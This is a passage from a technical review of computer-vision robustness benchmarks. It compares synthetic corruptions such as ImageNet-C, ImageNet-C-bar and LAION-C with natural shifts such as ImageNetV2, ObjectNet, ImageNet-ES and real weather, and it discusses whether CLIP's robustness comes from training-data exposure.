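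ImageNet-A is natural only in a limited sense, since its photographs are unaltered but were chosen because ResNet-50 misclassified them. As a result, models weaker than ResNet-50 score close to the 0.5% expected from random guessing. Among stronger models, each extra point of ImageNet accuracy comes with a gain of at least eight points on ImageNet-A. Rapid progress on ImageNet-A is therefore weaker evidence of general robustness than it seems.

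### What collection costs

Adding fog to 50,000 validation images takes only computing time. For a natural test set, somebody has to find or take the pictures, check every label, and match the categories to those that existing models can output. ObjectNet, for example, shares only 113 classes with ImageNet. Another researcher found label problems in ObjectNet, although accuracy still dropped substantially after he allowed for them. Natural test sets are also often small. One of the video datasets in Taori and colleagues' comparison has 1,109 images, which gives a sampling error of about ±3 percentage points at an accuracy of around 60%.

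Natural images also make it hard to learn why a model failed. A chair lying on its side on a bedroom floor differs from ImageNet's chairs in pose, viewpoint, background, lighting and camera. If the model calls it a ladder, any of these differences could be responsible. A synthetic corruption changes only one thing, and researchers can compare the result with the clean photograph. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2020) criticize older natural datasets for this problem and introduce three new ones designed around particular changes, including image style, geographic location and camera operation.

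### Effective robustness

Raw accuracy on a shifted set is also misleading because it partly reflects how well a model does on ordinary images. Taori and colleagues imagine one model that drops from 80% on ordinary images to 75% on shifted ones, and another that drops from 90% to 76%. The second gets slightly more shifted images right only because it was much better to begin with, and its accuracy fell by 14 points, compared with five for the first.

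To separate robustness from general accuracy, they first work out how well a model with a given clean accuracy usually does on the shifted set. They plot 78 standard models, which have no special robustness training and no extra data, and fit a line through them. Effective robustness is the distance from that line:

$$\rho(f)=\mathrm{acc}_2(f)-\beta\big(\mathrm{acc}_1(f)\big)$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1(f)$ is the clean accuracy of model $f$, $\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$ is its accuracy on the shifted set, and $\beta$ is the shifted-set accuracy the line predicts from its clean accuracy. Suppose a model gets 76% of clean images right and the line predicts 64% on the shifted set. If the model gets 67%, its effective robustness is 3 percentage points. An ordinary model should have an effective robustness near zero, whatever its clean accuracy.

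They fit the line on a logit scale, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which stretches out differences near 0% and 100%. On this scale, going from 50% to 60% counts as much as going from 90% to about 93%. Clean accuracy accounts for nearly all the variation in standard models' accuracy on ImageNetV2 and 95% of it on ObjectNet.

A model can have high effective robustness and still be worse to use. Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness (not to be confused with ImageNet-C's relative mCE), which is the change in shifted accuracy compared with the same network before the robustness treatment:

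$$\tau(f')=\mathrm{acc}_2(f')-\mathrm{acc}_2(f)$$

On one set of video frames, ResNet-50 networks trained to resist adversarial examples average 4.3 points above the line. But their accuracy on those frames is 8.5 points lower than the ordinary ResNet-50's, because the training lowered their clean accuracy so much. A worthwhile method has to improve both measures.

### 204 models in 213 test conditions

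Taori and colleagues tested their 204 models under 213 conditions, which took about a billion predictions. The natural tests were ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and four tests made from two video collections. Two of the video tests use a single frame per clip. The other two also include up to 20 similar neighbouring frames, and a model must classify every frame correctly to be counted as right. The synthetic tests were the ImageNet-C corruptions, several other corruptions, restyled images and adversarial attacks.

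Most robustness methods did not help with the natural shifts. One example is the ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix, which has the best ResNet-50 score on the ImageNet-C project's page. Its effective robustness is +14.2 points on ImageNet-C's corruptions but -0.1 points on ImageNetV2.

Training on far more data was the only approach that helped across several natural shifts, but the benefit was small and unreliable. The most accurate model, trained on 300 million extra images, lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2 instead of the 8.6 the line predicted. Another network trained on the same images fell slightly below the line. When the team cut the ImageNet training set to as little as 1/32 of its size, accuracy dropped but effective robustness on ImageNetV2 did not, so quantity alone doesn't explain the gains.

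They then calculated how well effective robustness to each corruption predicts effective robustness to each natural shift. The figures below are Pearson correlations, where 1 is a perfect match, 0 is no linear relationship, and a negative number means models better at one tend to be worse at the other. The figures exclude the standard models and, for single corruptions, are based on the published ImageNet-C files.

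| Synthetic test | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | Video, single frame | Video, worst frame | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All corruptions, averaged | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.02 |
| Brightness | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian blur | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| JPEG compression | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.44 | 0.80 | 0.03 |
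| Contrast | 0.26 | 0.28 | 0.17 | −0.61 | 0.15 |
| Fog | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.04 | −0.64 | 0.04 |

Both video columns come from the same collection, ImageNet-Vid-Robust. JPEG compression with the worst video frame is among the strongest pairs for any corruption, and fog with the same video test is the most negative. Several pairs, such as Gaussian noise with ObjectNet, show no relationship at all. No corruption correlates highly with every natural shift, and nothing predicts ImageNet-A. (Laugros and colleagues later found that a more balanced choice of corruptions predicts some natural shifts better.)

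The extreme values in the worst-frame column probably come from adversarially trained networks. Their predictions change less when an image changes slightly, which helps with noise, JPEG compression and neighbouring video frames, but they do badly under low contrast and fog. A few dozen such networks in the sample could produce both the 0.80 and the −0.64, even if JPEG compression and video are otherwise unrelated.

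Even when robustness to a corruption correlates with robustness to natural changes, training on that corruption doesn't necessarily improve natural robustness. One network trained on saturation changes loses only 1 point when colours become more or less intense, while an ordinary network loses 12. On the video test, the trained network loses 18 points and the ordinary one loses 19. Taori and colleagues found the same for brightness and Gaussian blur, the corruptions that looked most promising for predicting robustness on ImageNetV2 and ObjectNet.

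The way researchers store the images also affects the result. The published ImageNet-C files are JPEGs, so each image has been compressed as well as corrupted. When Taori and colleagues applied their own version of the brightness corruption in memory, without saving the images as JPEGs, its correlation with ImageNetV2 fell from 0.56 to 0.34, and with ObjectNet from 0.48 to 0.11. Differences between the two programs may account for some of the drop, but either way, correlations of this size are fragile.

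The ImageNetV2 result is weaker evidence against corruption tests than it first appears. Nearly all the models have an effective robustness on ImageNetV2 between −1.4 and +2.1 points, so there is very little variation to predict. Accuracy on 10,000 images also has a sampling error of nearly one point, although models tested on the same images share some of that error. Finally, ImageNetV2 contains ordinary, mostly clean photographs, and it isn't obvious why a network that can recognize noisy images should do better on them.

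ObjectNet is stronger evidence for Taori and colleagues' argument, because its shift is large and corruption scores still don't predict which models handle it well. However, the models tested all date from 2020 or earlier, and today's encoders were trained on far more varied images.

### Real blur and artistic renditions

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues reached a more favourable conclusion, partly because they chose different natural images. They collected 1,000 photographs that were already blurry and compared errors on them with errors on ImageNet-C's four synthetic blurs. Methods that helped with the synthetic blurs generally helped with the real ones too. This comparison tests ImageNet-C more fairly than ImageNetV2 does, because the natural and synthetic images are both blurry.

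The size of the improvement didn't carry over, though. The best augmentation method reduced average error on the synthetic blurs from 65% to 45%, but on the real photographs only from 58.7% to 51.7%. A team that expected the full 20 points would have got seven. (The blur errors listed for one larger network, ResNet-152, appear to be scores divided by AlexNet's, so they can't go into the same comparison.)

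They also found that augmentation helps on ImageNet-R, which is surprising because a painting of a dog isn't a degraded photograph. Taori and colleagues confirmed this when they added ImageNet-R to their comparison. The ResNet-50 with DeepAugment and AugMix, which gained nothing on ImageNetV2, is 10.2 points above the line on ImageNet-R. The correlation between corruption robustness and robustness to renditions is only 0.35 across all the non-standard models, but 0.76 among those made robust by methods other than adversarial training or extra data.

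The two teams therefore disagree more about how to summarize the results than about the results themselves. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues showed that synthetic augmentation can help with some natural shifts, and Taori and colleagues showed that it often doesn't help with others. One problem with ImageNet-R is that models may score well because they were trained on similar art. Models trained on huge collections of social media images do best, scoring up to 29.1 points above the line, but nobody outside the companies knows how many drawings and paintings those collections contain.

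### Real cameras under controlled light

It is possible to use a real camera without giving up control of what changes. Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 ImageNet photographs on a large screen in a dark room and photographed the screen about 202,000 times. The result is ImageNet-ES, where the letters stand for environment and sensor. They switched two ceiling lamps on or off and varied three camera settings:

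- **ISO** sets how strongly the camera responds to light. A high value brightens the picture but adds noise.
- **Shutter speed** sets how long light reaches the sensor. A long exposure is brighter, and anything that moves blurs.
- **Aperture** is the size of the lens opening. A wide one lets in more light but keeps less of the scene in focus.

The test half has 27 combinations of manual settings for each picture and lighting condition, plus five shots with automatic exposure. Since every shot shows a known original, researchers can attribute a change in the model's output to the capture. This control takes time, because the pauses that the team programmed between settings, lights and pictures add up to more than two days, and three people checked the results by eye.

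They fine-tuned a ResNet-50 on different mixtures of images and tested each version on matching subsets of three datasets:

| Fine-tuning images | ImageNet, % | ImageNet-C, % | ImageNet-ES, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cropped, resized and flipped | 85.8 | 51.0 | 49.6 |
| Plus simple colour changes | 85.8 | 51.7 | 50.4 |
| Plus colour changes, DeepAugment and AugMix | 85.5 | 57.4 | 49.1 |
| Cropped, resized and flipped, half of them real captures | 86.0 | 51.8 | 55.8 |
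| Everything above | 84.0 | 57.9 | 53.7 |

Adding DeepAugment and AugMix raised accuracy on ImageNet-C from 51.7% to 57.4% but lowered it on ImageNet-ES from 50.4% to 49.1%. Adding real captures raised accuracy by 6.2 points on ImageNet-ES and by less than one point on ImageNet-C. Among the three versions trained without real captures, the one with the highest ImageNet-C accuracy had the lowest ImageNet-ES accuracy.

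But this is one small experiment. The fine-tuning images came from about 1,000 originals, and a loss of 1.3 points could easily depend on the details of the setup. The real captures were also taken in the same studio and with the same camera as the test images, so it isn't surprising that they helped there.

In the same paper, however, a ResNet-50 that other researchers had trained with DeepAugment and AugMix scored 61.4% over all the manual settings, against 50.2% for the ordinary network. According to Baek, Park and colleagues, the augmented network had also been pretrained on a much larger version of ImageNet, so augmentation may not explain the whole improvement. Still, it would be wrong to conclude that digital augmentation harms performance on real cameras.

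Camera settings mattered as much as the choice of model. With automatic exposure, the ordinary ResNet-50 got only 32.2% right, though it labels 86.3% of the originals correctly. With the best manual setting, it got 80.1%. EfficientNet-B0, which has 5 million parameters, reached 83.8% at its best setting, while a model with 632 million parameters got 79.1% on automatic. The team picked the best settings after seeing the test results, so these figures are upper limits. ImageNet-C can't measure this kind of gain because its images are made by altering finished photographs.

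Automatic exposure did worse than the average manual setting, which is odd, and the studio setup may be part of the reason. A bright screen in a dark room is difficult for a camera's light meter. Screens also emit light, so the lamps affect them less than they would a real object. *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models* (Baek, Han and colleagues, 2025) addressed part of this with ImageNet-ES Diverse, which has 192,000 shots under six lighting arrangements. *Measurement Plasticity* (2025) explains that the new set shows printed pictures instead of a screen, so the room's lighting has a larger effect.

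A print is still flat, and it doesn't cast shadows on itself or shine like a metal kettle. *Separating Environment and Sensor Shift from Acquisition Protocol in Physical Vision Benchmarks* (2026) examines how far such scores reflect the capture procedure rather than the light and the sensor. Its pilot study uses photographs of scaled replicas of real objects in a fixed position, again with varied lighting and manual settings. It is not yet known whether choosing camera settings to suit the model keeps its advantage on real objects.

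### Real rain, snow, fog and night

Weather allows a more direct comparison because some ImageNet-C corruptions imitate it. *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) tested semantic segmentation models, which assign a category such as road, car or pedestrian to every pixel. All the models had trained on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes in good conditions. They were tested on Cityscapes images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at severity 3, and on ACDC, a set of photographs of similar streets at night and in rain, snow and fog.

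They scored each model by how far its predicted regions overlap with the correct ones, then correlated the synthetic and real scores:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All of ACDC | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

The overall correlation of 0.759 does not justify Agnihotri and colleagues' conclusion that researchers no longer need to photograph bad weather. Squaring it gives 0.58, so the synthetic average accounts for 58% of the variation in real scores, and models can still rank quite differently on synthetic and real images. The correlations are also between raw scores, so some of the 0.759 probably reflects general quality, because better segmentation models tend to do better on everything. Taori and colleagues removed this effect before calculating their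 correlations.

The individual results are more informative. Performance on synthetic snow predicts performance on real snow well, even though the two don't look much alike to a person. Synthetic fog predicts real fog poorly, perhaps because ImageNet-C's formula ignores distance. Brightness fails to predict performance at night because the ImageNet-C corruption makes pictures lighter, whereas night makes them darker and adds headlights and glare. Synthetic frost predicts real fog better than synthetic fog does, so choosing a corruption by its name isn't safe.

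Two studies from 2026 are more cautious about what such agreement shows. *Failure or Drift?* studies systems that use a single moving camera to build a map and locate themselves on it. An error in one frame can throw off every later position, so matching average scores, as one would for a classifier, isn't enough. The paper judges synthetic corruptions by whether they make systems fail in the same way as real ones do and whether they preserve the ranking of methods.

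*CrowdCC* (2026), a benchmark for counting people in crowds, adjusts its synthetic rain and snow to match labelled photographs of real weather. The appearance statistics it checks must fall between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the real images at every severity. This rules out unrealistically heavy snow, but the paper states that it doesn't establish whether the models that do best on the synthetic images would also do best in a real storm.

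### Which natural shifts a synthetic score can predict

A corruption score is a usable proxy when the real images have the fault that the corruption imitates and the only aim is to rank models. The evidence is strongest for blur and snow. The evidence also supports using an average over many corruptions as a rough first filter for street scenes in mixed bad weather, which agrees with what Michaelis and colleagues found for object detectors. For artwork and other renditions, the score is informative about networks trained with ordinary augmentation, but much less informative about a mixed group of models.

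A team needs real photographs to test models on fog, darkness and poor exposure, because the available corruptions predict performance in those conditions weakly or inconsistently. Corruption scores are even less useful for predicting performance on new viewpoints, new backgrounds and new collections of clean photographs. In those cases, clean accuracy already predicts most of the differences between standard models, and on ObjectNet the average corruption score adds almost nothing to that prediction.

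None of these results supports using a synthetic score to predict an error rate in the field. Even a modest sample of real images is better for that. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues needed only a thousand blurry photographs to find that most of a 20-point improvement had disappeared.

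## The case for replacing corruptions that models have already seen

Collections of real photographs can become outdated in the same way as ImageNet-C, because models trained on web images may already have seen images much like those in the test. Supporters of new corruptions argue that this eventually spoils any public test, because a corruption measures generalisation only if the model saw nothing like it in training. Exposure can come from uninspected training images or from an augmentation that happens to resemble a test corruption.

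### Augmentations that resemble the test

In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) began with a small experiment on CIFAR-10. They trained several networks, each with one simple type of augmentation, and tested them all on motion blur, which none had seen in training. The networks trained with geometric changes, such as shifting the picture sideways, still did much better than an ordinary network, while those trained with colour changes did no better.

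The likely reason is that each augmentation overlaid several altered copies of an image, and slightly shifted copies look blurred when overlaid. The training images therefore contained something very similar to motion blur, even though the training program left motion blur out.

To measure such resemblances, they used the internal features of a classifier. The last layer before a network's output represents each image as a list of numbers. For a transformation $t$, such as adding noise, they averaged how far those numbers move across a sample of images:

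$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\hat f(t(x))-\hat f(x)\big]$$

Here $\hat f(x)$ is the list of numbers for the clean image $x$, and $\hat f(t(x))$ is the list for the transformed one. Two transformations are similar if they move the numbers in the same direction by the same amount, even if the programs that implement them have nothing in common.

An augmentation scheme can produce thousands of different transformations, so the researchers also needed a way to compare a whole scheme with one corruption. Comparing averages works badly because a few relevant training examples can be enough to keep the error low. In one trial, they trained networks on a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur, then tested them on impulse noise. As they reduced the share of impulse noise in training, the average of the mixture moved steadily away from the test corruption, but the error stayed low until the share was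 almost zero.

They therefore used the closest example instead of the average one, and called the result the minimal sample distance:

$$d_{\text{MSD}}(p_a,p_c)=\min_{a\in\mathbb{A}}\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_{c\sim p_c}[f(c)]\big\|$$

Here $\mathbb{A}$ is a set of transformations sampled from the augmentation scheme $p_a$, and the second term is the average position of the corruption $p_c$. If a scheme's samples lie at distances 9, 7 and 1 from the average position of fog, its minimal sample distance to fog is 1, and adding a thousand more samples at distance 9 wouldn't change that.

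### 512 augmentation schemes on CIFAR-10-C

For the main experiment, they took nine simple transformations, five geometric and four affecting colour, and used every subset as an augmentation scheme, giving $2^9=512$ schemes. They trained networks with these schemes and compared each scheme's error on each CIFAR-10-C corruption with its minimal sample distance to that corruption, using 100,000 sampled augmentations per scheme. The figures below are rank correlations, where 1 means that schemes closer to a corruption always had lower error on it.

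| Family | Rank correlation between distance and error |
|---|---|
| Noise | Impulse 0.90, shot 0.83, Gaussian 0.76 |
| Blur | Motion 0.86, defocus 0.83, zoom 0.77, frosted glass 0.69 |
| Weather | Fog 0.68, frost 0.66, snow 0.65, brightness 0.27 |
| Digital | Elastic distortion 0.77, contrast 0.66, pixelation 0.35, JPEG compression 0.33 |

Twelve of the 15 are above 0.6. Mintun and colleagues suggest that the features may represent brightness poorly because it's a single property that already varies a lot between pictures.

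The correlations alone don't prove that resemblance causes the improvement. A scheme with more transformations is more likely to include one close to any given corruption, and training on more variety may help for other reasons. Another experiment addresses much of this concern. The researchers sampled 100,000 transformations from AugMix, an augmentation method that blends several simple edits, and sorted them by distance to the CIFAR-10-C corruptions. A network trained on only about 100 of the closest ones slightly outperformed one trained on all of AugMix. Training on the most distant ones instead lowered accuracy by about five percentage points.

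"Similar" here means similar to a network, which may not match what a person sees, as the noise experiments by Geirhos and colleagues suggest. Researchers therefore can't tell just by looking at the pictures whether a model has already been exposed to similar corruptions.

### ImageNet-C-bar: ten corruptions far from the original fifteen

If augmentations help because they resemble the corruptions in ImageNet-C, the improvement should shrink on corruptions that are unlike them. Mintun and colleagues tested this by building a second benchmark, written with a bar over the C and usually read as ImageNet-C-bar.

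"On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness" adapted 30 new corruptions from image filters and noise patterns available online, with ten strengths each, all weak enough for a person to recognise the picture. A program then assembled 100,000 possible test sets, each containing ten corruptions at five severity levels. It kept only sets on which an ordinary ResNet-50's average error was within 1% of its average error on ImageNet-C. Without that condition, the search for corruptions unlike those in ImageNet-C would have picked the most destructive ones.

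For each set, they measured how far every corruption was from its nearest neighbour in ImageNet-C. They built the benchmark from the ten corruptions that contributed most to the distance. These include a checkerboard that hides parts of the picture, concentric sine waves, bright sparkles, and a ripple like light through water. They settled the selection method before looking at how any augmentation performed, so they didn't choose corruptions to make particular methods perform badly.

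All seven augmentation methods had more errors on the new set:

| Training method | What it does to the training images | ImageNet-C error, % | ImageNet-C-bar error, % | Share of its improvement that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Only the usual crops and flips | 58.1 | 57.7 | – |
| AutoAugment | Applies combinations of edits found by automated search | 55.0 | 55.7 | 65% |
| Stylized-ImageNet | Repaints photographs in other styles | 52.4 | 55.8 | 33% |
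| AugMix | Blends several simple edits | 49.2 | 52.4 | 60% |
| Patch Gaussian | Adds Gaussian noise in square patches | 49.3 | 56.6 | 13% |
| ANT | Adds noise designed to be difficult for the network | 48.8 | 53.9 | 41% |
| DeepAugment | Distorts an internal representation of the image | 46.6 | 51.0 | 58% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | Both | 41.0 | 48.3 | 55% |

The last column compares each method's improvement over ordinary training on the two benchmarks. The comparison is approximate for ANT and the two DeepAugment rows because other teams trained those networks with different settings.

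Patch Gaussian and AugMix score almost the same on ImageNet-C, but AugMix is 4.2 points better on the new set of corruptions. ImageNet-C results would not have helped a researcher choose between them for unfamiliar conditions. The 4.2-point gap is far larger than the variation between training runs, which makes this the strongest evidence in the paper for testing on new corruptions.

Every augmentation method in the table still beats ordinary training on the new corruptions, and four of the seven keep more than half of their improvement, so ImageNet-C scores don't reflect exposure alone. The new corruptions were also deliberately chosen to be unlike those in ImageNet-C, so a random selection might well have reduced the improvements less.

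Results on the new benchmark depend on the choice of its ten corruptions as much as results on the old one depend on the choice of its fifteen. Without the checkerboard and one type of noise, AutoAugment's error is 57.3% and Patch Gaussian's is 57.2%, almost the same as the ordinary network's 57.4%. AugMix's error is still lower, at 54.3%.

Of five models that don't rely mainly on augmentation, three had error rates 2.3 to 3.4 points lower on the new set and two had slightly higher ones, so the new set is unlikely to be harder in general.

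Mintun and colleagues also suggest why Taori and colleagues disagree with Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues about natural shifts. Robustness may carry over only when the real images resemble the transformations used in training. That fits the finding that synthetic blur helps with real blur, although Mintun and colleagues didn't test real images.

### How much of CLIP's accuracy comes from exposure

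Web-scale training makes exposure much harder to control. Researchers have trained open versions of CLIP on LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned web images. CLIP learns to match pictures to text, so it can label a photograph by choosing the class name that fits best, without training on ImageNet. It does unusually well on drawings and other renditions, but LAION-400M contains many drawings, including near copies of 3.1% of the pictures in ImageNet-Sketch. ImageNet's training set contains near copies of only 0.04% of them.

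In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) first confirmed that similarity to the training images predicts accuracy. CLIP labelled about 35% of sketches correctly when the training set contained nothing much like them, and up to 69% when it contained a duplicate.

They then removed the similar images from LAION and trained CLIP again. For each test sketch, they found the most similar photograph in ImageNet's training set and deleted every LAION image that was closer to the sketch than that photograph. This removed 8.3 million of about 200 million images and left none that were closer to a test sketch than its best match in ImageNet.

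Deleting training images similar to those in ImageNet-Sketch lowered CLIP's accuracy on that benchmark from 50.2% to 44.8%. A model trained only on ImageNet, with the same accuracy on ordinary photographs, would be expected to get about 14%. Near matches to the test pictures therefore explain only about 5 points of CLIP's 36-point lead over such a model. On the renditions in ImageNet-R, accuracy fell from 72.9% to 69.5%. Deleting images similar to ImageNetV2, ObjectNet or ImageNet-A barely changed accuracy on those benchmarks.

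This evidence against the exposure explanation is weaker than it looks, because the deletion left many drawings in the training data. If the test contains a sketch of a dog, the method removes similar dog sketches but leaves sketches of teapots, from which CLIP can still learn what sketches look like.

Some of the same researchers went on to remove the whole style. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, labelled thousands of images by hand as photographs, renditions or something in between, and trained a classifier to sort the rest. They found that at least 6.4% of the supposedly cleaned training set, or roughly 11 million images, still consisted of renditions. They then trained CLIP on 57 million images that the classifier confidently identified as photographs, and compared it with CLIP trained on equally large mixtures:

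| Training set of 57 million images | Accuracy on photographs, % | Accuracy on renditions, % |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7 | 17.8 |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.0 | 39.6 |
| Photographs, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0 | 40.8 |

CLIP loses more than half of its accuracy on renditions, but none on photographs, when renditions are left out of its training set. The ratio hardly changed between training sets of 4 million and 57 million images, so a larger collection of photographs probably wouldn't have closed the gap.

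The two experiments are compatible. CLIP needs training examples of the same general kind of picture as a test image, but it doesn't need close matches to that image. By the same logic, a model trained on plenty of blurry photographs may do well on blurred ImageNet images it has never seen.

Neither experiment tested synthetic corruptions, though, and it's risky to assume that results for drawings also hold for noise. Nearly every photograph on the web has been JPEG-compressed, yet the CLIP model in *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* classifies only 33.5% of ImageNet-C's JPEG-compressed images correctly. Training on mild compression evidently doesn't prepare a model for severe compression in a test.

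### LAION-C: distortions that are rare on the web

The team behind *LAION-C* thinks that web-scale models have probably seen every realistic corruption. A test of generalisation would then have to use unrealistic ones. From a larger pool, the team chose six distortions that should rarely appear online and that each interfere with something a model needs in order to recognise objects:

| Distortion | What the program does | Mildest to strongest setting |
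|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile of the image with another picture of the same average colour | Tile size 4 to 28 |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the image as short, bent line segments | 224 to 60 columns |
| Glitched | Shifts random regions sideways and separates the colour channels | 4 to 20 regions |
| Luminance checkerboard | Makes alternate squares of a 14 × 14 grid much lighter or darker | Brightness changes of 50 to as much as 255 |
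| Geometric shapes | Covers the image with circles, squares and stars | 150 to 1,000 shapes |
| Stickers | Pastes on small patches from other photographs | 100 to 1,200 patches |

Each distortion has five severity levels. The team set the strongest so that either people or a mid-sized network would do no better than guessing. The source photographs come from the ImageNet validation set, but they are grouped into 16 broad categories, such as dog, boat and chair, because people can't choose reliably among ImageNet's 1,000 labels. With 273 photographs per category, the benchmark has 131,040 images.

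### Whether the distortions are really new to models

The team gives three reasons to think that LAION-C is further from web data than ImageNet-C is. First, searching LAION for noise, blur and similar terms quickly turns up images like those in ImageNet-C. Second, models do much worse on LAION-C than on ImageNet-C. Third, LAION-C has an FID of about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C. FID measures the distance between two image collections by comparing the average and spread of their features in a neural network.

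All three suggest that the distortions are new, but none of them shows it. Difficulty is a poor guide to novelty, since an image with 90% of the object covered would be hard even for a model that had seen thousands like it. FID has the weakness that Mintun and colleagues found in averages, because a collection can be very different from the test as a whole and still contain the few relevant examples a model may need. The web certainly has some photo mosaics and glitch art, so "much rarer in training" is a safer description of these distortions than "never seen".

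The team also wanted a benchmark that separates models better. Across nine models pretrained on LAION images, the paper reports a standard deviation of about 27% on LAION-C, compared with an average of about 10% on other common out-of-distribution tests. The 27% seems too large to come from differences between models alone, and probably also includes differences between severity levels. The paper's overall scores for 16 individual classifiers range from 19.2% to 67.5%, with a standard deviation of only about 16 or 17 points, even though the 16 include several old, weak networks.

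A benchmark can spread scores more widely and still rank models in much the same order. Among 40 models that score at least 60% on ImageNet-C, the two benchmarks' rankings have a Kendall's tau of 0.66, which means they put about 83% of model pairs in the same order, ignoring ties. A team that only needs to choose between two models would usually pick the same one with either benchmark.

LAION-C is more informative about particular weaknesses. The large BEiT-v2 model correctly classifies 43.8% of the images covered with stickers but only 11.8% of those covered with geometric shapes. A large CLIP model does the opposite, getting 22.4% on stickers and 55.4% on shapes. Both distortions hide most of the object, so few people would have predicted these differences from the descriptions.

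### Fine-tuning and the comparison with people

Low scores on LAION-C would mean little if its distortions had destroyed all the useful information in the images. To check, the team fine-tuned a large vision transformer, ViT-H, on more than 336,000 ImageNet training images with these distortions. This breaks the benchmark's rule against training on it, but the team only wanted to find out how much a model could learn.

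The team also tested 19 people in a darkened laboratory. Each of them saw 600 distorted images for 2.5 seconds apiece and had two more seconds to choose a category, giving 11,400 answers in total. The table puts their accuracy next to the fine-tuning results and the best score among the models listed individually. (The full study covered 58 models.)

| Distortion | ViT-H before fine-tuning, % | ViT-H after, % | Best model without fine-tuning on LAION-C, % | Best person, % | Average person, % |
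|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | 45.2 | 80.6 | 53.6 | 58.0 | 50.8 |
| Vertical lines | 51.2 | 93.6 | 58.2 | 55.3 | 43.6 |
| Glitched | 69.8 | 96.8 | 78.2 | 78.7 | 71.0 |
| Luminance checkerboard | 88.2 | 97.8 | 98.6 | 63.4 | 53.1 |
| Geometric shapes | 64.4 | 89.8 | 81.0 | 40.4 | 34.3 |
| Stickers | 24.6 | 67.4 | 53.4 | 35.7 | 29.1 |

Fine-tuning helped on every distortion, so most of the images are solvable. The strongest stickers are an exception, hiding about 92% of the object on average. Even the fine-tuned model gets only 14.3% of those images right, compared with about 6% for guessing, so we can learn very little about a model from a low score on them.

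In studies from 2016 to 2018, networks without special training fell far behind people under noise and blur. Here the best models roughly match the best person on three distortions and easily beat the best person on the other three. The best single model, EVA-G, averages 67.5%, while the best human average is 55.2%. Each participant saw only two distortions, so the human average combines different people's scores, using the top score out of about six people for each distortion.

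The team concludes that the best models really have become better at handling unexpected images. That seems at least partly right, because if exposure explained all of the improvement, even the best models should do very badly on distortions that are rare in their training data, and they don't. This weakens the case for discarding ImageNet-C, since some of the progress measured on it must have been real.

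These results don't show that the models see as well as people do. When stickers hide nearly all of an image, some models still find the right category, and the team suspects that they use the background that is still visible. A bit of water, for example, makes "boat" a good guess. That strategy would help in this test but would be dangerous in a system that has to recognise a boat on a trailer. Models and people also tend to fail on different images. Their agreement beyond chance is only about 0.15 to 0.45, where 1 means they always succeed and fail on the same ones.

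Training may also have prepared some models for these distortions. The EVA networks learned by filling in hidden parts of images, which is good training for recognizing objects behind stickers and shapes. The team mentions this as a possible reason for the networks' success. BEiT-v2 learned in a similar way but does badly on shapes, so this training can't be the whole explanation. Still, the EVA example shows how difficult it is to prevent prior exposure, even to a distortion that nobody has ever posted online.

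### LAION-C in use in 2026

LAION-C is already becoming a development target. *Back to Source* (Yang, Chen and Huang, 2026) used it alongside ImageNet-C to test a method that adapts a model to changing corruptions while detecting objects from unknown categories. The paper used severity 5 for ImageNet-C but only severity 3 for LAION-C, because of LAION-C's "significant difficulty".

LAION-C was built to measure how well models handle distortions they have not seen before. A model that has adapted to a distortion has already seen it, so only a score without adaptation measures this.

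The evidence is mixed on whether ImageNet-C is still a useful test. For the concepts studied in *SwordBench*, only two of ImageNet-C's 19 corruptions, Gaussian noise and shot noise, consistently lowered accuracy across different image encoders. That suggests the other 17 have become less useful for some purposes. But even if its corruptions are familiar, the full benchmark is still hard for ordinary CLIP and still distinguishes between newer encoders.

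Publishing a new set of corruptions every few years would test models on ones they haven't seen, but each replacement makes older results harder to compare with newer ones. Mintun and colleagues suggest treating corruptions like any other data and holding out some types for the final test. They add that ImageNet-C's four extra validation corruptions are too similar to the main 15 to be used this way.

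### Whether artificial distortions say anything about deployment

Cameras do not produce mosaics made of other photographs, so a hospital or a car manufacturer could reasonably ask why a model's score on such images matters.

The LAION-C paper responds that deployed models will encounter things nobody anticipated, and that familiar corruptions can't show how models will react to them. The distortions are meant as a "proxy for unseen challenges". Each also tests an ability with practical uses. Mosaics require a model to combine information from across the image, overlaid shapes require it to complete partly hidden objects, and the checkerboard requires it to adjust to local lighting.

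This reply works only if models can have a general ability to cope with the unexpected, one that helps with both mosaics and, say, glare on a wet road. Mintun and colleagues' results give this idea only limited support. Much of the robustness that networks gained from augmentation applied only to corruptions similar to the augmentations, and a mosaic isn't much like glare. But several methods kept over half of their improvement on very different corruptions, so some of what the networks learned was more general. *LAION-C* doesn't compare its scores with accuracy on real photographs, a comparison that would settle the matter.

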